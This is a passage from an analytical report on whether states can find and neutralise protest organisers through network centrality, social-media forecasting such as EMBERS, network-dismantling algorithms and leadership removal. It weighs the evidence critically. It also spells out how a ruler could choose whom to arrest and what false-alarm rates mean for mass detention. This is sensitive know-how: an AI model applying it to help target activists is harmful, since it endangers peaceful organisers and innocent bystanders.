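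The first step had an AUC above 0.9. The second had an AUC of 0.84 on a test sample balanced across account types and 0.77 on randomly chosen accounts. On the random accounts, the software therefore ranked nearly one pair in four in the wrong order. AUC also doesn't directly measure precision, which depends on how rare movement organisations are and on the score at which the software flags an account.

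The software labelled 33,700 accounts as movement organisations that had taken part in Black Lives Matter and 19,600 as ones that had taken part in the women's movement. Finding so many by hand would have been hard. But about half of them had little influence and behaved much like an average individual, so police with a list of organisations would still be far from knowing who was moving people to act. Most of these groups also wanted the public to find them, unlike people planning an illegal strike.

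Identifying public leaders may not require network analysis. For *The Role of Organizations in Networked Mobilization* (2025), a study of Chile's 2011 student movement, two people identified the presidents, vice presidents and secretaries of student organisations by reading Twitter profiles, websites and news articles. Network analysis would add most where organisers hold no public position, but researchers have the least independent evidence for checking its results in those cases.

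### Missing, false and hidden ties

A single missing tie can change who looks most important. If Grace and Farid talk only in person, the phone records contain no tie between them. Grace's betweenness then falls from 19 to 3, the same as Farid's, and Hugo ranks first with 4.

A false tie can distort the ranking as much as a missing one. If the records contain all the real calls but one of Farid's friends also dials one of Hugo's cousins by mistake, that call creates a second route between the two sides. Grace's score falls to 11.5, Farid moves into first place with 15, and the friend who misdialled goes from 0 to 4.5.

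Missing data is less of a problem in large networks. Calderoni reports that centrality scores in earlier studies of criminal networks were robust to data missing at random. Berlusconi (2013) compared kinds of court record that omit different amounts of information, and warned that the choice of record can affect centrality scores. But Calderoni quotes the study as saying that arrest warrants and judgments seemed reliable for identifying key players even when many people on the periphery were missing.

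However, leaders often stay out of phone records deliberately. In Operation Crimine, half of the 24 leaders did not appear in the phone data, so no analysis of those calls could have found them. Sources can also conflict about people who do appear. Calderoni and Superchi cite a comparison in which police intelligence, surveillance and joint offences gave "fundamentally different pictures" of one street gang.

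People can also change their ties on purpose. In *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016), Waniek, Michalak and colleagues asked whether someone could lower their centrality without losing influence over others. They proved that finding the best way to lower betweenness is so hard that no known method is fast enough for every large network. The same is true of closeness, a score based on how few steps separate a person from everyone else.

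A simple and good enough solution is to replace some of a person's direct ties with indirect ones through people they already know. In simulations on the network behind the 2004 Madrid train bombings, on artificial networks and on a fragment of Facebook with 333 users, this lowered the person's rank on all three scores. Changing only a few ties this way also hid the leading position of Mohamed Atta, a ringleader of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

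Keeping influence was harder. Waniek and colleagues measured influence with two models of how behaviour spreads, one of which assigns each person a threshold, as in Granovetter's crowd. When they allowed the most changes per round, the person kept or gained influence in four of the six combinations of network and model. In the other two, the person lost some influence by taking a lower profile.

They also tested whether a whole group could escape detection by software that divides a network into clusters. Results varied across seven such programs, and Infomap was the hardest to evade. A follow-up, *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* (Waniek and Rahwan, 2023), found that members of a group could also lower the group's combined importance scores using only what they knew about the ties around them.

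These simulations assume that the analyst sees only the altered network and looks only at its shape. A state that keeps old phone records would still have the earlier ties, and might notice that someone had suddenly dropped them. Waniek and colleagues conclude that security agencies need tools that account for the kinds of people and ties in a network. They also had not worked out how to evade eigenvector centrality. Their results show that someone with a low score may still be an organiser, but not that activists could stay hidden from a government that combines several kinds of data.

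### How much the periphery matters

Even an accurate list of the most central people might miss those who make a protest grow. In *Online social networks and offline protest*, Steinert-Threlkeld, Mocanu and colleagues (2015) examined almost 14 million tweets sent from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa between November 2010 and December 2011. The sample included everyday conversation because they did not select tweets about protest. They took daily protest counts from a database that software compiles from newspaper reports.

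The measure of coordination was how heavily people in a country concentrated on the same few hashtags on a given day. The scale runs from 0, when people use every hashtag equally often, to 1, when everyone uses the same one. The highest value, 0.85, came from Egypt on 2 February 2011, when supporters of President Hosni Mubarak attacked the protesters in Tahrir Square.

Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues found that more coordination on Twitter on one day went with more protests the next. The pattern remained after they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for region-wide events on particular days, and when they left out the days with the most protests. Coordination also predicted protest about as well after they added the share of tweets from media organisations, digital activists and the most active users. Media organisations' share was somewhat linked to protest independently,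 but digital activists' share was not. They concluded that coordination came from many ordinary users rather than a few prominent ones.

However, the study measures how people spread a message, and organisers may have done their work before that. Egyptians rallied around the hashtag #jan25, named after the date of the first big protest, but whoever chose that date may have tweeted very little. The study also could not show that the hashtags caused the protests, since people who had already decided to march may have tweeted about it first.

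Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, studied who spread a movement's messages. Their largest dataset contains about 30 million tweets about the 2013 protests that began in Gezi Park in Istanbul. They linked two users whenever one retweeted the other, then repeatedly removed the least connected users to separate the periphery from the core.

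Removing the five outermost layers cut the total audience for protest messages by slightly more than half. In data on the Occupy movement and Spain's Indignados, removing three layers had about the same effect. The number of protest tweets fell less sharply because core users wrote so many of them.

The periphery matters mainly because of its size. In the Gezi network, the two outermost layers held about 53% of the 1.9 million users, so the simulation removed more than a million people to halve the audience. Users in each layer had similar numbers of followers on average, so removing half the users should remove roughly half the audience. No police force could arrest that many people, though a government could affect them all by blocking Twitter.

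The core also had the highest share of users who had tweeted from around Gezi Park, and most of the information flowed outwards from it. It would have been a good place to start for anyone trying to identify who was in the park.

Together, the two Twitter studies suggest that targeting the most visible accounts would be ineffective, because protest messages can travel through many others. They are much weaker evidence that arresting organisers would be ineffective. A person who chooses the date, finds the lawyers or persuades a union to join may hardly appear on Twitter, and neither study measured what would have happened without that person. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues also warn that the state can see the coordination they observed and use it for targeted repression.

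### False alarms in a whole population

The mafia studies searched a few hundred people whom police had already linked to the organisation. A ruler searching a whole country for organisers would have a much harder task, because so few people are organisers.

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 are organisers. The base rate, the share of the population that truly has the trait being searched for, is one in 10,000. Software flags 90% of the organisers and only 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 900 people, but 0.1% of the other 9,999,000 is about 10,000 more. Its precision is

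*900 ÷ (900 + 10,000) ≈ 8%*.

So about 11 of every 12 people on the list are not organisers, even though the software wrongly flags only one non-organiser in a thousand. Healy's imaginary analyst was right that better data would help, but for even half the flags to be correct, the data would have to be good enough that the software wrongly flagged only about one non-organiser in 11,000.

No published test shows that software can achieve the error rates in this example when searching for organisers. If the model from Operation Infinito made mistakes at the same rate across a whole country, its list of suspected organisers would be almost useless. But precision rises steeply if the police can first narrow the search, for instance to 50,000 people who attended earlier protests.

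| Who is searched | Organisers among them | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million adults | 1,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 10 million adults, with the Infinito model's error rates | 1,000 | about 670 | about 270,000 | 0.2% |
| 50,000 earlier protesters | 500 | 450 | about 50 | 90% |

Narrowing the search leaves out the half of the country's organisers who had never been to a protest. A second check, such as officers looking into each person flagged or a language model reading their messages, could also shrink the list.

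A police force that obeys the law can't arrest 10,900 people because 900 of them are probably organisers. It has to justify each arrest to a court, and organising a peaceful protest may not be a crime. Calderoni notes that in the mafia cases, a court would have rejected attendance at a meeting as proof that someone was a leader. Calderoni suggests using centrality to decide whom to investigate further, so that police can gather proper evidence before they ask a judge for a wiretap.

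The standard of proof can be lower for measures short of prison. Under Italy's anti-mafia law, a judge can place a suspect under special surveillance for one to five years without a criminal conviction. The order can forbid the suspect to meet people with convictions, and police can then ask to monitor their target's communications. Calderoni proposes using network analysis to choose candidates for these orders. In a democracy, judges can refuse to grant them, but a ruler who controlled the judges could easily use similar powers to isolate organisers.

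A ruler who doesn't care about innocent people could detain everyone on the list. That would mean about 12 arrests for each organiser caught, and roughly one in 900 of the country's adults would be detained. A brutal government might accept that, especially if it needed to hold people for only a week. It could also question them, cancel their passports or cut off their phones, which would require less prison space. With the Infinito model's error rates, however, it would have to detain about 400 people for each organiser caught, and nearly 3% of all adults, which would strain even a large prison system.

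Mistakes are also politically damaging. Centrality measures tend to flag people with many contacts, so the innocent people on the list would probably include priests, shopkeepers and union clerks known to whole neighbourhoods. Their arrests could anger more people than the arrest of an unknown organiser, and in Siegel's simulations even a little such anger could produce a bigger protest. The arrests could also spread fear, because nobody could tell which ordinary contacts had led to a neighbour's arrest.

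Accepting more false alarms can help a ruler find organisers whose scores are only slightly above normal, but it doesn't help find people missing from the data, such as the 12 bosses in Operation Crimine who never came up in the tapped calls. To catch people like them, the police would need another source, such as an informer or a record of who met whom.

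## How well protests and new movements can be forecast

A government that knows when and where a protest will happen can sometimes stop it without finding the organisers. In 2013, people in Chengdu, China, used the social network Sina Weibo to call for a demonstration on Saturday 4 May against a local chemical project. The city government saw the posts, made that Saturday and Sunday working days, and ordered students to be in school. A few hundred people turned up, while more than 10,000 joined a similar protest in Kunming on the same day. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, conclude that watching social media helped Chengdu's government contain the protest, although the two cities may have differed in other ways.

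Chengdu's officials only had to notice an announcement, which is much easier than forecasting a spontaneous protest. Nobody sets a date for a spontaneous protest, so the forecaster has to judge whether a fare rise or a police killing will bring people out. Forecasting a movement that has not yet formed is harder still, because its future organisers may not have met. Researchers often call all three tasks "forecasting", but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

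### A four-year trial in Latin America

The main historical trial tested EMBERS, a system funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, that began forecasting unrest in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes its design, and *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports how it performed. The system used tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages, food prices, exchange rates and figures on the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online. It sent about 40 warnings a day, each giving a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason and a probability.

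Five models produced the forecasts. The planned-protest model searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. The volume model counted hundreds of protest-related words in tweets and news, and combined the counts with exchange rates, Tor use and databases of political events. The query-expansion model started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", found other words that appeared in the same tweets, and searched again with those. In Venezuela in 2014, this turned up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a topic that no fixed list of keywords would have included. The cascade model tracked topics as they spread from Twitter users to their followers, and the baseline model projected the past rate of protests forward. Another program merged duplicate alerts and could send out more alerts for higher recall or fewer for higher precision, depending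 on which an analyst preferred.

An outside organisation, the American research group MITRE, scored the forecasts. EMBERS emailed each alert to MITRE as soon as it was ready, so nobody could revise a forecast afterwards. MITRE's analysts compiled a list of protests from major newspapers and compared the alerts with it. Each match earned up to four points, one each for the date, place, group and type of protest. The lead time ran from the alert to the day a newspaper reported the protest.

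| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Mean quality score (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

By month 36, then, 87% of alerts matched a real protest, and EMBERS had given warning of 79% of the protests on MITRE's list.

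The task was easier than these figures suggest. The ten countries had hundreds of protests a month between them, so even a rough guess had a fair chance of matching one. *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2015) tested the planned-protest model alone and allowed a match when the alert was up to 300 km from the protest and, at the loosest setting, several days out. The average error was much smaller, at 45 km and 1.19 days. Comparison with a model that simply projected past rates is a better guide to the system's skill. In 2013, EMBERS got all four details right almost twice as often as that model.

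### Announced protests

EMBERS did well largely because organisers announce their plans publicly, since it is hard to gather a large crowd without publishing a time and place. In the 2015 paper, Muthiah and colleagues investigated 288 protests and found that people had discussed 225 of them (78%) in the media beforehand. Another 49 were clearly spontaneous, and 14 were uncertain.

Much of this information was in ordinary news. In March 2014, the planned-protest model gave an average of 4.57 days' warning from news and blogs, compared with 2.82 from Twitter and 2.44 from Facebook. The 2016 team also ran the whole system on one kind of source at a time. Recall fell by about a third without social media, and the warnings came much later when the system used only social media.

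Two failures show how heavily EMBERS relied on reading announcements correctly. In March 2015, about a million Brazilians protested to demand the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the first protests but missed the sudden growth in their number. The team had recently changed the program that converts phrases such as "next Saturday" into dates, and its Portuguese rules, translated from the Spanish ones, didn't work well enough. In Mexico, EMBERS predicted a nationwide protest for 1 December 2014, but not which cities would take part or how big it would be. Protesters had chosen the anniversary of the president's inauguration and were using the hashtag #1Dmx, which the software could not recognise as a date. Today's language models would probably not make either mistake.

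However, the 78% figure comes from countries where protest is mostly legal. If announcing a march leads to arrest, organisers will announce it late, use coded language or tell only people they trust. This makes the protest harder to forecast but also harder to join, so punishing announcements may help a ruler even if it makes forecasts worse.

### Protests that nobody announces

Brazil's protests of June 2013 were a harder test. They began over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais. Millions of people eventually took part, and their complaints widened to include corruption, public spending and police brutality. In 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast the rise and fall in the number of protests that month. Two years later, Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged that EMBERS had missed the start of the protests.

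EMBERS did better once the protests were under way. On 27 June, for example, about 5,000 protesters clashed with police near a football stadium in Fortaleza, and EMBERS had issued an alert the day before. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from the planned-protest model, so it was mostly finding plans for the next march in a movement already in the news. That model still tracked Brazil's protests less well than Venezuela's in 2014. The 2015 paper attributes this to how many of Brazil's protests were spontaneous.

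The 2016 team also tested EMBERS on unusual surges of protest. They used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect from each group in each country. They called a count surprising if it differed from that estimate by more than five standard deviations (a measure of how widely a quantity varies). EMBERS caught more of these surprising events than a model that projected the previous three months forward. But that model was bound to do badly, because the test consisted of departures from those three months. The surprising events also included the Brazilian protests of June and July 2013, most of which took place after the outbreak that EMBERS had missed.

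Public posts may contain few clues before a sudden outbreak of unrest. *Study of Manifestation of Civil Unrest on Twitter* (2021) examined riots in Johannesburg and protests over the Burayu massacre in Ethiopia, and found clear signs of unrest on Twitter during the events but few beforehand.

The results from China look better at first. Qin and colleagues tested a simple alarm for every day from 2010 to 2012 in 316 prefectures, which are administrative areas that usually centre on a city. The alarm went off whenever a local user posted certain keywords on Weibo. It went off the day before 115 of 130 strikes and 42 of 43 anti-Japanese demonstrations.

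But the strike alarm went off on 104,241 of the 346,020 prefecture-days (about 30%). A random alarm that went off equally often would have caught about 39 of the strikes, so the posts did contain useful information. Still, only about one alarm in 900 came the day before a strike on the researchers' list. The true precision was somewhat higher because the list was incomplete. When the researchers read all the posts from the 100 prefecture-days with the most strike-related messages, they found 23 strikes on the list and 14 that were not.

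That reading took about two hours, so Qin and colleagues estimate that checking three years of strike alarms for the whole country would take 2,080 hours, roughly one person's working year. They did not test whether the readers could have identified coming strikes from the previous day's posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts containing strike keywords, only five were about an upcoming strike, while 178 were about one in progress. Big cities, which have more Weibo users, would also set off the alarm more often, whether or not a strike was coming.

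One of the researchers' checks suggests that the signal was real. Weibo posts about strikes rose from an average of 2.5 on ordinary days to 48.1 on the day before a strike, whereas posts about coal mine accidents were no more common on the day before an accident than on other days. However, the researchers tested the alarm only on strikes and anti-Japanese demonstrations, because these were less likely to be censored. Organisers of a protest against the government would have had more reason to keep their plans off Weibo.

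Roadblocks in Bolivia are far more common. In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) tried to predict whether protesters would block any of six major roads there. Their best model combined the seasonal pattern of past roadblocks with the meaning of news headlines, as measured by language software. They tested it on 1,762 days between August 2021 and June 2026, using only information from before each forecast.

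One day ahead, it had an AUC of 0.677, which means that when comparing a day with a roadblock to a day without one, it gave the wrong day the higher risk almost a third of the time. A standard statistical model that used only the dates of past roadblocks did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.704, because a road that is blocked today is often still blocked tomorrow. The headlines alone were almost useless, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.51 for most forecasts up to a week ahead, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

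Adding the news to the seasonal pattern did improve the probabilities, cutting a standard measure of their error by 10.9%. At one setting, the combined model caught 78% of the days with roadblocks, and 51% of its warnings were correct. But there were roadblocks on about 40% of days, so predicting one every day would have been right about 40% of the time. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti note that local assemblies or union negotiations often precede roadblocks without leaving a record. A government with informants at those meetings would know things that aren't in the headlines.

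### Movements that have not yet formed

Researchers trying to forecast a movement before it exists have mostly looked for conditions that make one likely. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, predicted which countries would have a major armed or unarmed conflict in the following year. A campaign counted as one if it had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week, and sought a fundamental change such as the fall of the government. Their models used slow-changing facts such as population, wealth and religious divisions, along with yearly counts of political events in the news. They trained the models on the years up to 2008 and tested them on later ones.

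The best models had an AUC of 0.978 for armed conflict but only 0.829 for unarmed conflict, up from about 0.75 in earlier attempts. However, the models predicted whether there would be a campaign in a given year, including one already under way. This is easier than predicting that a new one will begin.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 show what such a score means in practice. The model that did best on unarmed conflict gave these probabilities for countries that had an unarmed uprising that year:

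| Country | Forecast probability of unarmed conflict in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% |
| Egypt | 50.7% |
| Tunisia | 0.3% |
| Bahrain | 0.2% |
| Jordan | 0.1% |

The forecast for Egypt was impressive, but the model gave Tunisia, where the wave of uprisings began, almost no chance of one. It also gave Egypt a 50.7% chance of such a campaign in 2012, when the dataset records none, although serious unrest continued.

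Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari expect the events that set off uprisings to remain very hard to predict. The uprising in Tunisia began when one man, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. In Egypt, Wael Ghonim, a Google engineer who helped lead the protests, had planned a demonstration against police brutality and did not expect so many people to respond.

A yearly forecast would be of limited use to a ruler who wants to prevent an uprising. He could respond by hiring more police or lowering the price of bread, but the forecast would not show when or where an uprising might start or who would be involved.

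Language models may be better at forecasting how events develop, because they can follow an argument or a chain of events in the news. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on five real events. The researchers changed the names and shifted the dates so that the models could not simply remember what had happened. Each model read a timeline of news and public opinion up to a certain day, then estimated the chances of later developments and when they would occur. Answering 50% to every probability question would score 50 out of 100, and a similarly simple method of guessing dates would score about the same.

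OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 75.0, and the other five models scored between 63.4 and 70.6. GPT-5.5 scored 75.3 on the probability questions, which means that it gave an average probability of about 75% to what actually happened, with the near future weighted more heavily. Frameworks that let a model plan in steps, debate with copies of itself or simulate a society did not improve results for the one model the researchers tested them on. Newer models may well do better.

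The five events were a harassment dispute at a university, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the US ruling on TikTok, a financial crisis at the computer company Super Micro, and an escalation in US tariffs. None was a mass protest. The models also received an organized timeline of an event that had already begun. This is more like forecasting the later weeks of Brazil's protests than the first week, and even less like predicting that a movement will form.

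### Checking forecasts that governments act on

Grill (2021), in *Future Protest Made Risky*, reviewed 53 papers on predicting unrest, published between 2010 and 2019, and criticised both their methods and their purpose. Researchers rarely released the data used to train and test their systems, so outsiders could not easily judge the results. Many papers also did not clearly distinguish predicting a protest from detecting one that had already started. Even in EMBERS, which was scored independently, an alert only had to arrive before the newspaper report, so it could in principle match a protest that was already taking place.

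Grill's larger objection is that the field treats protest as a risk to governments and companies, and almost never considers protesters' views. Its funders included the US Air Force, the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, and one paper suggested that its system could help police stop protests completely. The EMBERS team argued that forecasts could help governments respond to grievances before people felt they had to march, and might even encourage some dictatorships to negotiate a transition by showing them what citizens really thought. Grill replies that people usually protest after a government has heard their demands and refused them, so better information would not solve the problem. Grill concedes that forecasting might have legitimate uses, such as uncovering human rights abuses, but calls for an end to this kind of research and to governments' use of it.

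Even if the data were released, successful prevention would make protests look unpredictable, as it does in Andirin and colleagues' model. Suppose software forecasts 100 protests, all of which would have taken place, but the police quietly prevent 60 of them and newspapers report the other 40. The software's precision would be 40% by EMBERS's scoring method, although every forecast was right.

Conversely, if the police close a square because of a false alarm and nobody comes, they may believe they prevented a protest. Chengdu is unusual because a few hundred people still turned up and Kunming offered a comparison. Without either, a researcher could not have told whether the city government had stopped a large protest or reacted to a few angry posts.

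The published trials are most informative about countries where governments let most protests go ahead, and about systems that use public data. They did not test what a state could learn from private messages, phone records and informants about a new movement that is already planning in secret. Finding such a group depends more on access to its conversations than on forecasting.

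## Whether removing central people breaks up a group

Even if the police have read a movement's messages and know who its central people are, arresting those people will stop the movement only if the others can neither carry on without them nor replace them. Some researchers have studied this by deleting points from networks on a computer, and others by looking at what happened after governments captured or killed the leaders of armed groups.

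### Dismantling a network on a computer

The best-known simulation, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), compared two artificial networks rather than groups of people. Each network had 10,000 points and 20,000 ties. In one, every point had roughly the same number of ties. In the other, most points had only a few ties and a small number of hubs had very many, as on the World Wide Web.

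When Albert and colleagues removed 5% of the points at random from the network with hubs, the average distance between the remaining points did not change, because a random choice nearly always picks a point with few ties. When they instead removed the best-connected 5%, the average distance doubled, and after about 18% the network broke into many small pieces. The network without hubs broke up at about 28%, and it made little difference whether they chose the points at random or by their number of ties. Siegel's simulated protests followed a similar pattern.

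Real networks can be more fragile. A map of the internet broke up after losing about 3% of its points, best-connected first, and a sample of the web broke up after losing 6.7%. Even so, removing 3% of a movement of 100,000 people would take 3,000 arrests, and removing 18% would take 18,000. In a planning group of 60, 18% is only 11 people.

Later researchers looked for better ways to choose whom to remove. Finding the smallest set of points whose removal breaks up a network is so hard that exact answers exist only for small networks. In *Machine learning dismantling and early-warning signals of disintegration in complex systems*, Grassia, De Domenico and Mangioni (2021) therefore trained software on these solved networks and then applied it to much larger ones. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) introduced a program called MIND and showed a real social network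 breaking into small pieces after 7% of its members were removed. The paper lists arresting key members of criminal organisations as one use of such methods.

Machine learning has added little to methods for breaking up networks. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods on 185 real networks, the largest with 1.69 million points. It counted a method as successful once the largest connected piece held no more than 10% of the original points.

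| Method | Uses machine learning | Share of points removed (median) | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | No | 77.3% | 100% |
| Most ties first, ranked once | No | 20.0% | 100% |
| Most ties first, ranked again after each removal | No | 16.1% | 100% |
| CoreHD | No | 10.7% | 100% |
| FINDER | Yes | 15.3% | 100% |
| MIND | Yes | 14.7% | 85.4% |
| LLM4CN | Yes | 19.5% | 54.6% |

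The medians cover only the networks that each method completed, so small differences mean little. But CoreHD, which dates from 2016, did at least as well as the learning methods and typically took less than two seconds. It repeatedly strips away points connected to the rest by a single tie, then removes the best-connected point left. LLM4CN, which draws on a language model, typically took well over an hour. A ruler with a complete map of a movement could therefore use an old program and an ordinary computer to choose whom to arrest, though the map would be much harder to get.

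### Networks that repair themselves

All these methods need data on the complete network, but police records can leave out the leaders investigators are looking for, as the tapped calls did in Operation Crimine.

In these tests, a movement also counts as defeated once its network splits into disconnected parts. But strikers in ten cities with no contact between them can still walk out on the same day if they all heard the date on the radio. A movement may also stay well connected and still fail because the police arrested the only person the dockers' union trusted.

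A further assumption is that nobody forms new ties. In the nine-person phone network used earlier to compare centrality scores, Grace links Farid's friends to Hugo's cousins. If the police arrest her, the largest group still connected has four people. But if Farid phones Hugo the next day, seven of the eight people still free are connected again. The new tie shortens the path from Farid's friends to Hugo's cousins from four calls to three, but it also makes the group more exposed, because anyone tapping Farid's phone will now hear Hugo.

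Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) found both effects in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*. They used Dutch police intelligence on a criminal network to simulate how its members would replace people the police removed. Targeted removals could make the network more efficient but weaken its internal security. Duijn and colleagues advised police to act early, before a network has organised itself to withstand losses, and to expect a long effort against an established one. The first arrests may be useful to a government with good surveillance mainly because they make the remaining members contact one another.

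A group also needs time to reorganize after losing members. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of a criminal network mapped by Brazil's federal police, notes that police can treat the network as fixed if they strike again before it has settled into a new shape. Software that identified all the central people in advance would let police arrest them in one night, making the real case more like the simulations.

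Police operations rarely match ideal targeting. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazil's federal police raided a ring that shared child abuse images on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) used the case data to compare the arrests with ideal targeting. The arrests damaged the network about as much as random losses would have. To break it up completely, police would have had to target about 60% of the core, which was the 7.4% of users who shared relevant content.

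Removing a few central people may also be less effective than spreading confusion. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market, using records of 16,847 sales among 7,295 users. Removing the market's most important members worked well only on a large scale. When an attack touched only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals deterred more buyers. A government could spread similar confusion by announcing false protest dates or posing as organisers. But committed activists may be harder to deter than drug buyers, who can shop elsewhere if they become nervous.

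### Killing or capturing the leaders of armed groups

Researchers disagree about what happens to armed groups after governments remove their leaders. In a 2009 study described in University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting from 1945 onwards. Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that 70% of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher share than among the groups whose leaders were targeted. Jordan concluded that targeting leaders was misguided and might even prolong a group's life.

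That comparison has a weakness. Governments probably try hardest to remove the leaders of the groups they find most difficult to defeat, and those groups might have lasted longer anyway.

*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston, 2012) dealt with this by comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, agents working for the American army reportedly got the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa to drink poisoned coffee, but he became only mildly ill. Johnston collected 118 attempts, 46 of which removed the leader, from 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003. Countries where attempts succeeded were similar in wealth, democracy and military personnel to those where attempts failed, though they tended to have larger populations.

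A campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. The first figure is uncertain because it is based on about a hundred cases, and anything from about 12 to 43 points would fit the data. Johnston also checked whether failed attempts had hurt the government, which would have made the successful ones look more effective than they were. The failed attempts seemed to have little effect either way.

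*Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price 2012) followed 207 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2008. Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on whether Price assumed that the effect lasted one year, two years or permanently. Following groups over time matters because groups that survive longer have more time to lose a leader. A simple count would therefore find many long-lived groups among those that lost leaders, making the loss look less damaging than it was.

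Jordan (2012) replied to both studies in *Article Review 15*, pointing out that only 30% of the groups in Price's data that lost a leader ended within two years. If a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible. Jordan also objected that Johnston's failed attempts are an imperfect comparison, since the same groups may have lost leaders on other occasions. Jordan argued that a full test needs groups that kept their leaders throughout.

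The disagreement is partly about how much success to expect. About 9% of the campaigns in Johnston's data ended in an average year. Johnston estimates that removing the leader raised this share by about 28 percentage points, to roughly 37%. Even with this large effect, most campaigns would outlast the year. Johnston's comparison is the most convincing evidence that removing a leader does damage, but it is consistent with Jordan's point that most groups survive it, at least for a while.

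Price and Jordan agree that groups become harder to destroy as they get older. After about 20 years, the loss of a leader has little effect. This fits the advice from the Dutch simulation to act early, and it means that a new movement is more vulnerable than an established one. An NDU Press review (2023) of Jordan's later book describes how Hamas's leadership survived 81 targeting incidents, helped by a well-organised bureaucracy, social services and community support. A group in its first months has not had time to build these.

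The evidence on size is less clear. Price's data include the following counts.

| Members | Groups that lost a leader and later ended | Groups that ended without losing one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100 to 999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |

The gap is widest among the smallest groups and disappears among the largest, but only six of the largest groups lost a leader, and simple counts like these understate the damage for the reason given above. Price's full analysis found no significant link between a group's size and how long it lasted. The Belfer Center's summary of the study, *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, reports that the effect of losing a leader held across group sizes. Even the largest category starts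 at 10,000 members, far fewer than a national protest movement can bring out in a day.

### Chicago's list

Police can also identify people and then do little with their names. In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a list of those at highest risk of involvement in gun violence. The scoring method, from the Illinois Institute of Technology, was a simple form of network analysis. It linked people who had been arrested together and gave a higher score to anyone within one or two links of a homicide victim.

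*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide over the next year. Homicides in the city fell, but they had been falling before the list existed.

People on the list were 233 times as likely to die by homicide as the average resident, but their risk was still only 0.7% in a year, and just three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list. By 2015 the developers reported a better version, in which 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

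The police also had no clear plan for using the list. Their leaders gave district commanders hardly any guidance. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that the researchers watched at police management meetings. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it. Those people had more recorded encounters with police than the comparison group, but were not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

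They were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on only nine people. The list was meant to prevent violence, but the police told the researchers that detectives looked through it for suspects after a shooting, which is the most likely explanation for the extra arrests.

The police in the Chicago pilot mostly contacted people rather than removing them, so the pilot can't show what mass arrests would have achieved. It shows how a programme can identify people and then fail to act on that information. A ruler who ordered the police to detain all 426 people would have avoided that problem, but he would also have detained hundreds who were not about to shoot anyone.

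### From armed groups to mass movements

No study described here measures what happens when a government arrests the leaders of an unarmed movement. Johnston's method would be hard to apply because police who go to a union organiser's home to make an arrest usually succeed, which leaves few failed attempts for comparison. This section therefore has to rely on evidence from armed groups and criminals, some of which is more relevant to unarmed movements than the rest.

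Price argues that because terrorist groups are violent, secret and built around values, they depend heavily on their leaders. Danger binds members to a charismatic leader. Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works or training a successor. Inspiring people to make sacrifices is also harder than paying them. Jordan replies that many of these groups have rules and records, and that some offer members money or other personal benefits.

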